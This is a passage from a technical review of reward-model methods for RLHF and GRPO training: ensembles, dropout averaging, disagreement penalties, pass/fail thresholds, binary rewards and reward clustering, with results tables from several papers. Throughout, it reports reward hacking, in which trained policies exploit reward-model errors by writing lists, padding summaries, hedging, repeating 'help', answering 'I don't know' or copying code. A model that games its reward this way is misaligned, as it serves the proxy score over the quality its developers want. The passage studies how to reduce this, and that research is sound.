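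If that holds for a reward model, averaging dropout readings can do little better than an ordinary pass. With ρ at 0.8, the average of four dropout readings has an error variance of 0.85v, while the ordinary score has about 0.8v and takes a quarter of the compute. Any error that persists no matter which units are dropped, such as ranking Farah below Sock, remains in both. It is therefore unsurprising that averaging four dropout readings did not improve on raw scores in Viswanathan and colleagues' benchmark.

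Scoring the same answer several times makes more sense when the scorer is a language model that writes out its judgement, because sampling the text can give a different score each time. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, repeated scoring by such a judge often changed the sign of an answer's advantage. Averaging would reduce that variation but not the judge's consistent biases.

### Separately trained reward models

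Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can still differ because training involves random choices. To study how much these choices matter, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models of each size for each task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and summarising news articles accurately.

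On test data similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more when picking one answer out of many. Given 16 Reddit summaries, two 3-billion-parameter models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% of the time if they didn't.

Models that shared a pretraining seed also shared more of their overestimates. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 points above the average summary. That gain was 89% as large when scored by models with the same pretraining seed and 76% as large when scored by models with different ones. An ensemble whose members differ only in their fine-tuning seed will therefore miss some errors that an ensemble with varied pretraining seeds would reveal.

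Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and combined the scores in four ways. The table gives the win rates when the 3-billion-parameter ensembles picked the best of 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies. The win rate is how often a larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons, judged the chosen answer better than one from the starting policy. With a single reward model, it was 85.3% for summaries and 77.9% for dialogue.

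| How the five scores are combined | Summaries, same pretraining (%) | Summaries, different pretraining (%) | Dialogue, same pretraining (%) | Dialogue, different pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

Giving the reward models different pretraining helped under every rule, and the plain mean did best in every column. More cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the summarisation task, where the individual models were probably noisier.

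The researchers also trained policies with PPO and scored their summaries with the larger reward model. For 770-million-parameter reward models and the weakest KL penalty, the average score was 1.43 after training with a single reward model, 1.56 with the mean of five models that shared their pretraining, and 2.04 with the mean of five that did not. Reward hacking was clear with the smallest reward models, and averaging reduced the damage but did not prevent it. When the KL coefficient fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the score dropped from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with the five models that did not share their pretraining.

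These scores may overstate the quality of the policies, since the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. The ensembles also did better when PaLM 2, which was not trained on those comparisons, was the judge, but this evaluation revealed more reward hacking.

### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the policies' answers that the ensembles had failed to prevent. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists, but after training against the ensemble with varied pretraining, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the posts. In the news task, which rewarded accuracy, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

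Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores could not remove the incentive to make them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy's outputs move far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They think Monte Carlo dropout may fail in the same way.

That remark is the paper's only discussion of Monte Carlo dropout. The researchers used ordinary dropout while training their reward models, but their ensembles combine separately trained models. Viswanathan and colleagues cite *Helping or Herding?* for a baseline they call an ensemble, but it averages four scores from one model, each computed with dropout. Its weak results are therefore evidence about dropout averaging, but provide little evidence about ensembles of separate models.

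Models from different companies might seem likely to make more varied mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated and converted the average correlation into a number of independent votes:

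effective votes = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ).

The equivalent number of independent votes is v, the variance of a single score, divided by the variance of the average. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five models were equivalent to 1.96, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while the predicted accuracy of the vote with independent errors was about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

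Kohli also used 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a task much closer to reward modelling. The correlation was 0.44, so the nine models were worth only 1.99 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single model, although a developer would need labelled data to identify that model. Weighting the models by their accuracy did not improve the result.

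Choosing models from different companies helped little. In the sentence task, the average correlation was 0.39 between models from different families and about 0.44 between models from the same family. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Some of this correlation may come from debatable answers, since a model that sides with a large minority of people counts as wrong. But on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli's exact figures may not carry over to an ensemble of reward models, which give continuous scores rather than votes.

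### Using disagreement as a penalty

An ensemble also shows how much its members disagree, and a developer can use that to lower the reward of doubtful answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean with two more cautious rules. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score in the ensemble. Uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracts a penalty from the mean:

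reward = mean(r₁, …, r_M) − λ · variance(r₁, …, r_M),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose five reward models all give one answer a score of 3. They give another answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, perhaps because it exploits a fault in the last model. The table shows how each rule scores the second answer. It also shows how many of the five models must overrate an answer by the same amount to raise its reward, assuming all five would otherwise agree.

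| Rule | Reward for scores of 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | Models that must overrate an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 1 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 2.4 | 1, but the gain is limited |
| Median | 2 | 3 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0 | 3 |
| Minimum | 2 | 5 |

Only the mean ranks the second answer above the first. Averaging reduces the faulty model's overestimate to a fifth of its size, but the policy still gains by raising that model's score further. With a variance penalty, an overestimate of x by one model changes the reward by x/5 − 0.16λx². At λ = 0.1, the policy can gain at most 0.625 points from the fault, at x = 6.25. If all five models overrate the answer by the same amount, the variance is zero and every rule adds the whole overestimate to the reward.

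A disagreement penalty also lowers the score of a good answer when the models disagree about it. If four models underrate an unusual but excellent answer and one scores it correctly, the scores look the same as in the example. The penalty then steers the policy away from an answer it should learn.

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the median or minimum of several reward models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own arbitrary offset for the prompt, because the minimum may always come from the model with the lowest offset. They therefore added a small term to the reward models' training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

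Offsets also distort variance penalties. Suppose one model scores two answers 2 and 3, while another scores them 13 and 12. The variance is 30.25 for the first answer and 20.25 for the second. With λ = 0.1, the penalty lowers the first answer's score by one point more than the second's, solely because of the offset between the models. Subtracting each model's average score for the group before combining the models makes both variances 0.25.

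λ also needs retuning for a reward model whose scores are on a different scale, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this, since the standard deviation doubles along with the mean.

### How well cautious scoring worked

Coste and colleagues used a design like Gao, Schulman and Hilton's, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxy reward models on the same 46,000 prompts, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. In some experiments, they reversed a random quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO, or picked the best of up to 12,500 answers.

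When 44-million-parameter proxies were used to pick the best answer, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single proxy. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when the proxies' scores were averaged, but not when either of the two cautious rules was used. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) eliminated it. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2 to do the same, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

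The ensemble's disagreement during training helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance between the five proxies grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised their mean, but only by about 20% under an uncertainty penalty with λ = 0.1. So without the penalty, the policy moved towards answers on which the proxies disagreed.

The rule for combining scores mattered more under PPO than when picking the best of many answers. With 7-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, PPO policies trained on the mean beat those trained on a single proxy 50.8% of the time. Worst-case scoring raised this to 57.9% and uncertainty weighting to 59.0%, with standard deviations of 3 to 4 points. When the researchers picked the best of 12,500 answers with 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules won about 58% of the time.

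Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. Their reward models were mostly larger, which may explain why the mean did well. The type of label error may also matter. Human judges may consistently favour longer answers, and every member of an ensemble can learn that bias, whereas reversing labels at random favours no particular kind of answer. Coste and colleagues' design therefore seems to favour ensembles more than real preference data would.

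### A less favourable comparison from 2026

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared an uncertainty-weighted ensemble with a single reward model under Dr. GRPO, which normalises using only the mean. The ensemble had three members and a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of their scores. Each member was smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar.

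They also tested their own method, SignCert-PO, which uses one reward model. It calculates how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move before an answer's advantage changed sign:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

Here A is the advantage, h is the list of numbers that the last layer receives for the answer, and h̄ is the group's average of those lists. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, which shrinks it most when a small change in the reward model could reverse it. The method sets the limit ε for each batch so that Δ is below ε for a chosen share of answers, between 10% and 50%, and the advantages of those answers change sign.

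The table gives the share of answers that a gold model rated above a reference answer. The policies had between 1 and 3 billion parameters.

| Policy and task | Before training (%) | Single reward model (%) | Uncertainty-weighted ensemble (%) | SignCert-PO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
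| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, general instructions | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, general instructions | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The ensemble did worse than the single reward model in all four summarisation settings and better in both settings with general instructions. In those two, it only brought the policy back to about where it had started. An ensemble of three full-sized models scored 5.9% with Pythia 1B, so small reward models were not the whole explanation. One summary from a policy trained with the ensemble was mostly the word "help" repeated. Either all three reward models overrated such text or the penalty was too weak to discourage it.

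These results do not establish how well ensembles can perform. Ono and colleagues do not report the strength of the penalty, and four of the six ensemble results come from a single training run. Three members may also be too few, since Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of four clearly outperformed ensembles of three. Still, the results show that a disagreement penalty is not a safe default.

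SignCert-PO's large lead with Pythia 1B is partly due to when the researchers measured the results. The policy trained on a single reward model had reached 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. A simpler version that doesn't use h and subtracts the same amount from the size of every advantage in a batch scored 54.3%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving less weight to answers that score near the group's average, which doesn't require estimating each answer's uncertainty.

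### The cost of extra scores

An ensemble of five reward models needs five fine-tuning runs, five sets of weights in memory and five passes to score each answer. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the four extra sets of weights take about 56 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Varying the pretraining seed also requires five pretraining runs, which few developers could afford for a large model. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained T5 models so that others working at small scale could skip the pretraining.

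Dropout averaging needs no extra training or copies of the weights, but it needs extra scoring passes. In Viswanathan and colleagues' GRPO runs, taking four dropout readings and sorting the answers into levels made training 15% slower. The increase is modest because each step also includes generating the answers and updating the policy's weights. Ono and colleagues' ensemble took about as long per step as the single reward model (roughly 7.5 seconds with Pythia 1B), but only because its members were smaller.

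Several reward models can also share most of their weights. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one 1.3-billion-parameter network three output layers. Policies trained against it with PPO reached gold scores similar to those of policies trained against three full reward models. The shared network needed one pass through the training data, while each full model received three. However, its three outputs are likely to share errors because they all depend on the same features of an answer.

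Weight averaging combines the reward models themselves into one. In WARM (weight averaged reward models), which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, developers fine-tune several reward models and average their weights. Scoring an answer then takes one pass and one set of weights, although developers still have to fine-tune every model. If the models were linear, the combined model's score would equal the average of the separate scores, but for deep networks the two can differ. Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on weight averaging has covered only models that share their pretraining, which are the ones most likely to share errors. The combined model also returns a single score, so developers can't penalise disagreement between the original models.

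## What is gained and lost when scores become pass or fail?

A pass/fail threshold keeps only whether each answer scored above a cutoff. Unlike averaging, it isn't meant to make the scores themselves more accurate. It removes all score differences among passing answers and among failing ones, which helps if those differences were mostly noise and hurts if they reflected real differences in quality.

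### Perfect ranking with misleading gaps

Viswanathan and colleagues base their argument for discrete scores on a simple model of a reward model's errors. They assume that the answers to a prompt fall into a limited number of quality classes, and that answers in the same class are equally good. An answer's score is a linear function of its class plus an error:

r(a) = s · u(a) + d + η(a).

Here u(a) is the answer's class number, s is the gap between the average scores of neighbouring classes, d is the prompt's offset and η(a) is the error. They also assume that the error is always smaller than s/2, so every answer scores higher than any answer in a lower class.

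Their last premise is that a policy can learn the error, because the error depends on features of the answer such as hedging. They are concerned with cases where the policy can raise η more easily than u.

A reward model that fits these premises ranks every better answer above every worse one, but it can still be oversensitive. The earlier formulas for discriminative ability and specificity follow if the errors are uniformly distributed between −s/2 and s/2. Dividing each error by s puts it between −½ and ½, so the errors of two answers correspond to a random point in a unit square, and each probability is an area in that square.

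For two answers one class apart, the score gap is 1 plus the better answer's error minus the worse answer's error. The gap is no larger than the tolerance ε only in one corner of the square, a right triangle with two sides of length ε and an area of ε²/2. Discriminative ability is therefore

D(ε) = 1 − ε²/2.

For two equally good answers, the gap is just the difference between their errors. It exceeds ε in two opposite corners, which are triangles with sides of length 1 − ε and a combined area of (1 − ε)². Specificity is therefore

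Spec(ε) = 1 − (1 − ε)² = ε(2 − ε).

The average of the two measures is ½ + ε − ¾ε², which peaks at 5/6 when ε = 2/3. If the threshold is instead midway between two classes, every answer in the upper class passes and every answer in the lower class fails, so both measures equal 1 at any tolerance below 1.

The average of specificity and discriminative ability is a poor guide to how well a policy would learn. A policy could learn nothing from a reward model that gave every answer the same score, but that model would have a specificity of 1 and a discriminative ability of 0, for an average of ½. The raw scores in this example have the same average at zero tolerance, although they rank the classes perfectly and a policy could learn a lot from them.

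Reinforcement learning also applies no tolerance, because each gap affects the update in proportion to its size. The correlation between scores and true classes may therefore be more informative. If half the answers are good, this correlation is 0.87 for the raw scores and 1 for the midpoint threshold, so the threshold still does better, but by less than the comparison at zero tolerance suggests.

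### When the classes' scores overlap

Real reward models sometimes score a bad answer above a good one, which bounded errors rule out. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis with two classes and normally distributed errors. Let σ be the standard deviation of the errors and ρ = s/σ the distance between the classes in those units. For raw scores,

D(ε) = Φ(ρ(1 − ε)/√2) and Spec(ε) = 2Φ(ερ/√2) − 1,

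where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With a threshold at the midpoint, each answer falls on the correct side with probability Φ(ρ/2). The threshold puts a good and a bad answer in the right order only if both fall on the correct side, and it separates two equally good answers if just one does:

D = Φ(ρ/2)² and Spec = 1 − 2Φ(ρ/2)Φ(−ρ/2).

They prove that the average of the two measures is higher with the threshold for every value of ρ and every tolerance below 1. But the advantage falls to only about 0.012 near ρ = 1.2, and approaches zero when the classes are so far apart that the raw scores are nearly perfect.

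The threshold looks less favourable when judged by correlation with true quality. The table compares the two for a large group in which half the answers are good. The correlations were calculated for this report, and the raw averages use the best tolerance for each ρ.

| Distance between classes, ρ | Pairs the raw scores rank correctly | Average of D and Spec, raw | Average of D and Spec, threshold | Correlation with quality, raw | Correlation with quality, threshold |
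|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The threshold improves the correlation only when ρ is above about 2.4, where the raw scores already rank 95% of pairs correctly. For a less accurate reward model, the distance from the cutoff is informative because an answer far above it is more likely to be good than one just above it. At ρ = 2, the threshold cuts the share of reversed pairs from 8% to 2.5%, but it turns 27% of pairs into ties.

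Correlation doesn't measure the risk that a policy will learn to exploit the errors. Under a threshold, more hedging raises the reward only if it moves an answer over the cutoff. That can't happen with bounded errors, so the incentive to hedge disappears, but it can happen with normally distributed errors. In the normal case at ρ = 2, a bad answer passes 16% of the time, rising to 50% if the policy increases the answer's error by one standard deviation.

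### How realistic the premises are

Assuming linear scores does no harm when there are only two classes, because a straight line fits any two averages. With three or more classes, the assumption requires the average scores to be equally spaced, which training on comparisons doesn't guarantee. Whatever the spacing, a single cutoff would merge some classes that differ in quality, which is a reason to consider more than two score levels.

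The assumption that errors are bounded is much harder to defend. The Wimbledon scores violate it, because the correct answers spread over 18 points and one scores below a wrong answer. Viswanathan and colleagues also assume that errors vary equally in every class, which they say probably would not hold in practice. If good answers' scores vary more than bad ones', the best cutoff is below the midpoint between the two classes.

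The model also treats errors as unrelated to quality. But a feature such as length might mislead on some prompts and reflect real effort on others. If so, removing its influence would also discard information.

The premise that policies learn the reward models' errors has the best support. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, policies learned to write lists and longer summaries because every reward model in the ensemble gave them higher scores.

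### The median is usually in the wrong place

A developer has to know where the classes lie to put a cutoff at the midpoint between them. A cutoff at the group's median doesn't require this and works with any reward model, whatever its units. But it passes about half the answers regardless of how many are good.

If a share p of a class passes, the cutoff separates 2p(1 − p) of the pairs within that class. For evenly spread errors and a cutoff δ units of s from the class's centre, this gives the formula that Viswanathan and colleagues derive for oversensitivity:

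oversensitivity = max(0, ½ − 2δ²).

A cutoff separates no pairs of equally good answers when δ is ½, the midpoint between two classes, and half of them when δ is 0, the centre of a class. When every answer to a prompt is equally good, the group's median falls close to the centre of their class. Raw scores with a tolerance of only 0.3 would separate slightly fewer pairs, 49%.

The next table shows how a median threshold affects a group of eight answers, assuming the reward model ranks every good answer above every bad one.

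| Good answers in the group | Good answers that fail | Good–bad pairs separated | Equally good or equally bad pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 31% |
| 6 | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 7 | 3 | 57% | 57% |
| 8 | 4 | no such pairs | 57% |

When a group has fewer than four good answers, the same percentages apply in reverse order, and bad answers pass instead. A policy that succeeds half the time produces exactly four good answers in only 27% of groups. The median fits worse as the policy improves from there, because at a success rate of 80% only 5% of groups have exactly four good answers, and 17% have only good answers.

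These mistakes have a large effect on training. If half the answers in a group of eight get 1 and half get 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so full normalisation gives advantages of +1 and −1. The advantages are the same whether the group contains four excellent answers and four terrible ones or eight equally good answers. When the answers are equally good, the update teaches the policy whatever feature happened to separate the top four scores from the rest.

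Leaving out the division by the standard deviation keeps advantages small when raw scores are close together, but a median cut removes this protection. Every group of eight then has four passes and four fails, so the advantages are always +0.5 and −0.5, however close the raw scores were.

### A fixed threshold and its missing zero

With a fixed threshold, all the answers in a group can pass or all can fail, and the group then changes the policy only through the KL penalty. With a 90% pass rate, this happens in 43% of groups of eight. The compute used to generate and score those answers is wasted, but the policy also avoids learning to prefer one good answer to another.

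A single cutoff is hard to choose because each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary offset. A cutoff of 0 might separate good answers from bad ones on one prompt and be higher than every answer's score on the next. A developer could instead pass any answer that outscores a reference answer to the same prompt, which cancels the offset.

But a reference answer is itself good or bad, and its score has its own error. If the reference is good, its score falls between those of two randomly chosen good answers a third of the time, so one passes and the other fails. Averaging the scores of several good references makes this more common. The average of ten lies near the centre of the good answers' scores, where the cutoff separates 48% of pairs of equally good answers if errors are evenly spread. An ideal reference would score between the good answers and the bad ones, and finding it is the same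 problem as finding the midpoint.

### What the discarded detail was worth

An answer's score on a scale from 0 to 1 equals the share of cutoffs on that scale that the answer clears. An answer that scores 0.6 clears every cutoff below 0.6 and no others. A pass/fail reward keeps the result for one cutoff and discards the results for all the others.

In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) measured what is lost with pass/fail scores on a task where the original score was exact. A network drew a box around the main object in a photograph, and its reward was the overlap with the true box, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. They trained some networks on the overlap itself and others only on whether it exceeded 0.5 or 0.75. The table shows the approximate share of held-out images on which the trained network's best guess exceeded each level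 of overlap.

| Training reward | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if overlap exceeds 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Pass if overlap exceeds 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Full overlap | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Training with each pass/fail reward produced boxes that met its cutoff but were little better, because improving a box that already passed didn't raise its reward. Sampling more boxes per image didn't fix this, since all passing boxes still received the same reward. The stricter cutoff didn't worsen results on the easier test, so a developer who must choose one cutoff may do better with a high one, provided that the policy reaches it often enough to learn.

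The researchers trained the networks on full overlap with their own method, TailRL, which maximises the average logarithm of the probability of clearing each cutoff. They trained the other networks with MaxRL, which is identical to TailRL when the reward is pass/fail, so the comparison is close to a test of the reward alone.

For each cutoff, TailRL divides one unit of credit equally among the answers that clear it. Four boxes with overlaps of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 receive credits of 0.05, 0.12, 0.22 and 0.52. The best box has 1.5 times the overlap of the second-best and gets 2.4 times the credit. (The method then subtracts the group's average credit.)

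Detailed rewards also help only if the algorithm uses them. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a language model to speed up C++ programs, with a reward equal to the speedup for correct programs and 0 for wrong ones. Before training, 2.1% of attempts were both correct and faster than the original. Under GRPO, the model learned to copy the original program, as it might have with a pass/fail reward for correctness. More than 98% of its programs passed the tests, but the best of 1,024 attempts averaged 0.98 times the original speed. With TailRL, the model made more errors, but its best attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original.

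All these rewards were measurements, so a box with an overlap of 0.9 really is better than one with 0.75. A similar difference in a reward model's score might come from hedging or length. The results therefore show what is lost by using a threshold when the detail it discards is accurate, which is the least favourable case for thresholds. With a learned score, TailRL's emphasis on rare high values could be harmful, because those are often the least accurate.

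### Rewards that start out as yes or no

The best results for binary rewards come from judging answers on a new yes-or-no question rather than applying a threshold to an existing score. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) set out to reduce false statements by language models. For each answer, their system retrieved passages from relevant web pages, and a second language model checked whether the answer contradicted them. The answer received what they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which was 1 if the checker found no contradictions and 0 if it found any.

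They compared it with VeriScore, a continuous reward that splits an answer into claims and returns the share that the retrieved passages support. Both runs used GRPO, and the results below are for Qwen3-8B.

| Measure | Before training | VeriScore | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers (%) | 61.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| Wrong answers to short questions (%) | 60.6 | 42.3 | 27.6 |
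| AlpacaEval, judged quality of answers | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The binary reward and VeriScore both reduced false claims, but VeriScore made the answers worse in other ways. A policy can raise its share of supported claims by adding statements that are true but irrelevant or obvious. For example, an answer with six supported claims and two false ones has a VeriScore of 0.75. Adding eight obvious truths would raise the score to 0.875, while the binary reward would stay at 0 until the policy removed both false claims.

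Under the binary reward, the average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Part of the gain on short questions comes from answers of "I don't know", which contain nothing false and therefore receive a reward of 1. The trained model gave this answer to 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

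The policy could also exploit the binary reward. When the KL penalty was too weak, it learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which rarely contradict anything. Raising the penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.003 prevented this.

Chen and colleagues also tried the simplest alternative, a pass/fail cutoff of 0.5 on VeriScore, but the trained model still lost general quality. They then asked the contradiction checker for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a verdict, and the policy exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles. So neither converting a flawed score to pass/fail nor using a better check with a graded output was enough. However, a cutoff of 0.5 passes an answer even if nearly half its claims lack support. They don't report testing a cutoff that required support for every claim, which would have been closer to the binary reward.

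Yes/no judgements can also improve the reward model itself. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from human reviewers' written comments on pairs of answers. A language model extracted principles from the comments, such as clarity or accuracy, and recorded whether each answer satisfied them: yes, no or partially. The researchers discarded the "partially" verdicts (13.8% of the total) and kept only principles on which the reviewers agreed. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model to predict whether a given answer satisfies a given principle.

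The table compares it with two reward models trained on similar data. RM-Bench and JudgeBench both measure how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers.

| Training labels | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better (Bradley–Terry) | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes or no, for helpfulness only | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Yes or no, for many principles | 83.6 | 76.3 |

Switching from comparisons to yes/no labels accounted for only 1.4 and 2.5 points of the improvement. The rest came from training on many principles and giving the reward model the one that mattered for each kind of test question. When the researchers had it judge only accuracy, its scores fell to 81.9% and 70.9%.

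They also trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO, using a version of the reward model that generates reasoning before its verdict. The policy's score on Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 for a policy trained on the Bradley–Terry model. Only the first reward model generates reasoning, so the two differ in more than their labels.

The reward in this training was the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no", which can take any value. *RLBFF* is therefore evidence for yes/no labels but not for thresholds. It does suggest placing a threshold at zero, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely, because that cutoff would mean the same thing on every prompt. A reward model trained only on comparisons has no such natural zero.

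### How many wrong verdicts training can tolerate

Any threshold on an imperfect score passes some bad answers and fails some good ones. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how much such errors matter by deliberately corrupting the results of programming tests. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on short Python problems, each with three tests, and rewarded each program with the share of tests it passed. They then evaluated the trained models with the correct test results.

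The main experiment reversed all the results in a group together, with a given probability. With no errors, the models scored 0.890 on average over two evaluations late in training. The average stayed within 0.01 of this at error rates up to 20% and was 0.02 lower at 30%, but it fell substantially at 40%. The estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018.

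Reversing a whole group does limited harm because it exactly reverses the advantages. With an error rate of p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its correct value, so at 20% the average update still points the right way and is 60% as large. This calculation leaves out PPO-style clipping and a small penalty for badly formatted answers, which the researchers never corrupted.

Errors that affect individual answers did more damage. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B when 10% of the results were wrong.

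| What each error reverses | Final score | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.884 | 4 |
| All tests for every answer in the group | 0.883 | 6 |
| One test for every answer in the group | 0.881 | 2 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.863 | 2 |
| One test for one answer | 0.852 | 2 |

Uniform groups may explain part of the difference. If all eight answers are correct and an error marks them all wrong, the rewards are still equal and the policy doesn't change. If an error marks only one answer wrong, full normalisation gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. If each answer had a 10% chance of being marked wrong by mistake, 57% of all-correct groups of eight would contain at least one error. A threshold on a reward model's scores produces errors in individual answers rather than whole groups, because it is applied to each answer separately.

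A reward model also repeats its errors. If it overrates hedging, it does so every time, and a policy can learn to exploit that. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so a policy in their experiments could not learn to exploit them. The 20% figure therefore doesn't carry over to thresholded scores, even though the threshold in the ρ = 2 example misjudges only 16% of answers.

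One experiment came closer to producing persistent errors by replacing the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one also passed more of the incorrect ones. These were single runs, and the judges may differ in other ways, but the pattern is what we would expect if the policy had learned which wrong programs the smaller judge would accept.

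## Do a few score levels work better than two?

A single cutoff leaves only two rewards, however much the answers vary in quality. A few more levels recover most of the lost detail. If scores are spread evenly over a range, two equal bands keep 75% of their variance, three keep 89% and five keep 96% (the share for K bands is 1 − 1/K²). Choosing the boundaries is harder. A median threshold, for example, always splits the group in the middle, even when all the answers are equally good.

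### Grouping answers by score

Viswanathan and colleagues propose reward clustering, in which the number of levels depends on how far apart a group's scores are. The reward model scores each answer several times with dropout. The standard deviation of answer i's readings, σᵢ, serves as an estimate of the uncertainty in its score μᵢ. The algorithm treats scores as normally distributed and computes the probability that two of them lie within a chosen gap Δ:

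P(|rᵢ − rⱼ| < Δ) = Φ((Δ − d)/s) − Φ((−Δ − d)/s),

where d = μᵢ − μⱼ, s = √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Each answer starts in its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. It uses complete linkage, so the similarity of two clusters is that of their least similar pair of answers. Merging stops when every remaining merge would join a pair whose probability is below a chosen level p*. The clusters then receive consecutive whole numbers as rewards, in order of their average scores, and GRPO normalises these as usual.

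For the two Skywork reward models, Viswanathan and colleagues take four readings at a dropout rate of 0.02 and set Δ to 10 and p* to 0.8. If dropout barely changes the scores, the seven Wimbledon answers merge as follows.

| Step | Largest score gap in the new cluster |
|---|---|
| Djokovic and Strýcová merge | 0.4 |
| Sock and Farah merge | 0.5 |
| Hingis joins Sock and Farah | 3.1 |
| Cabal joins Sock, Farah and Hingis | 6.5 |
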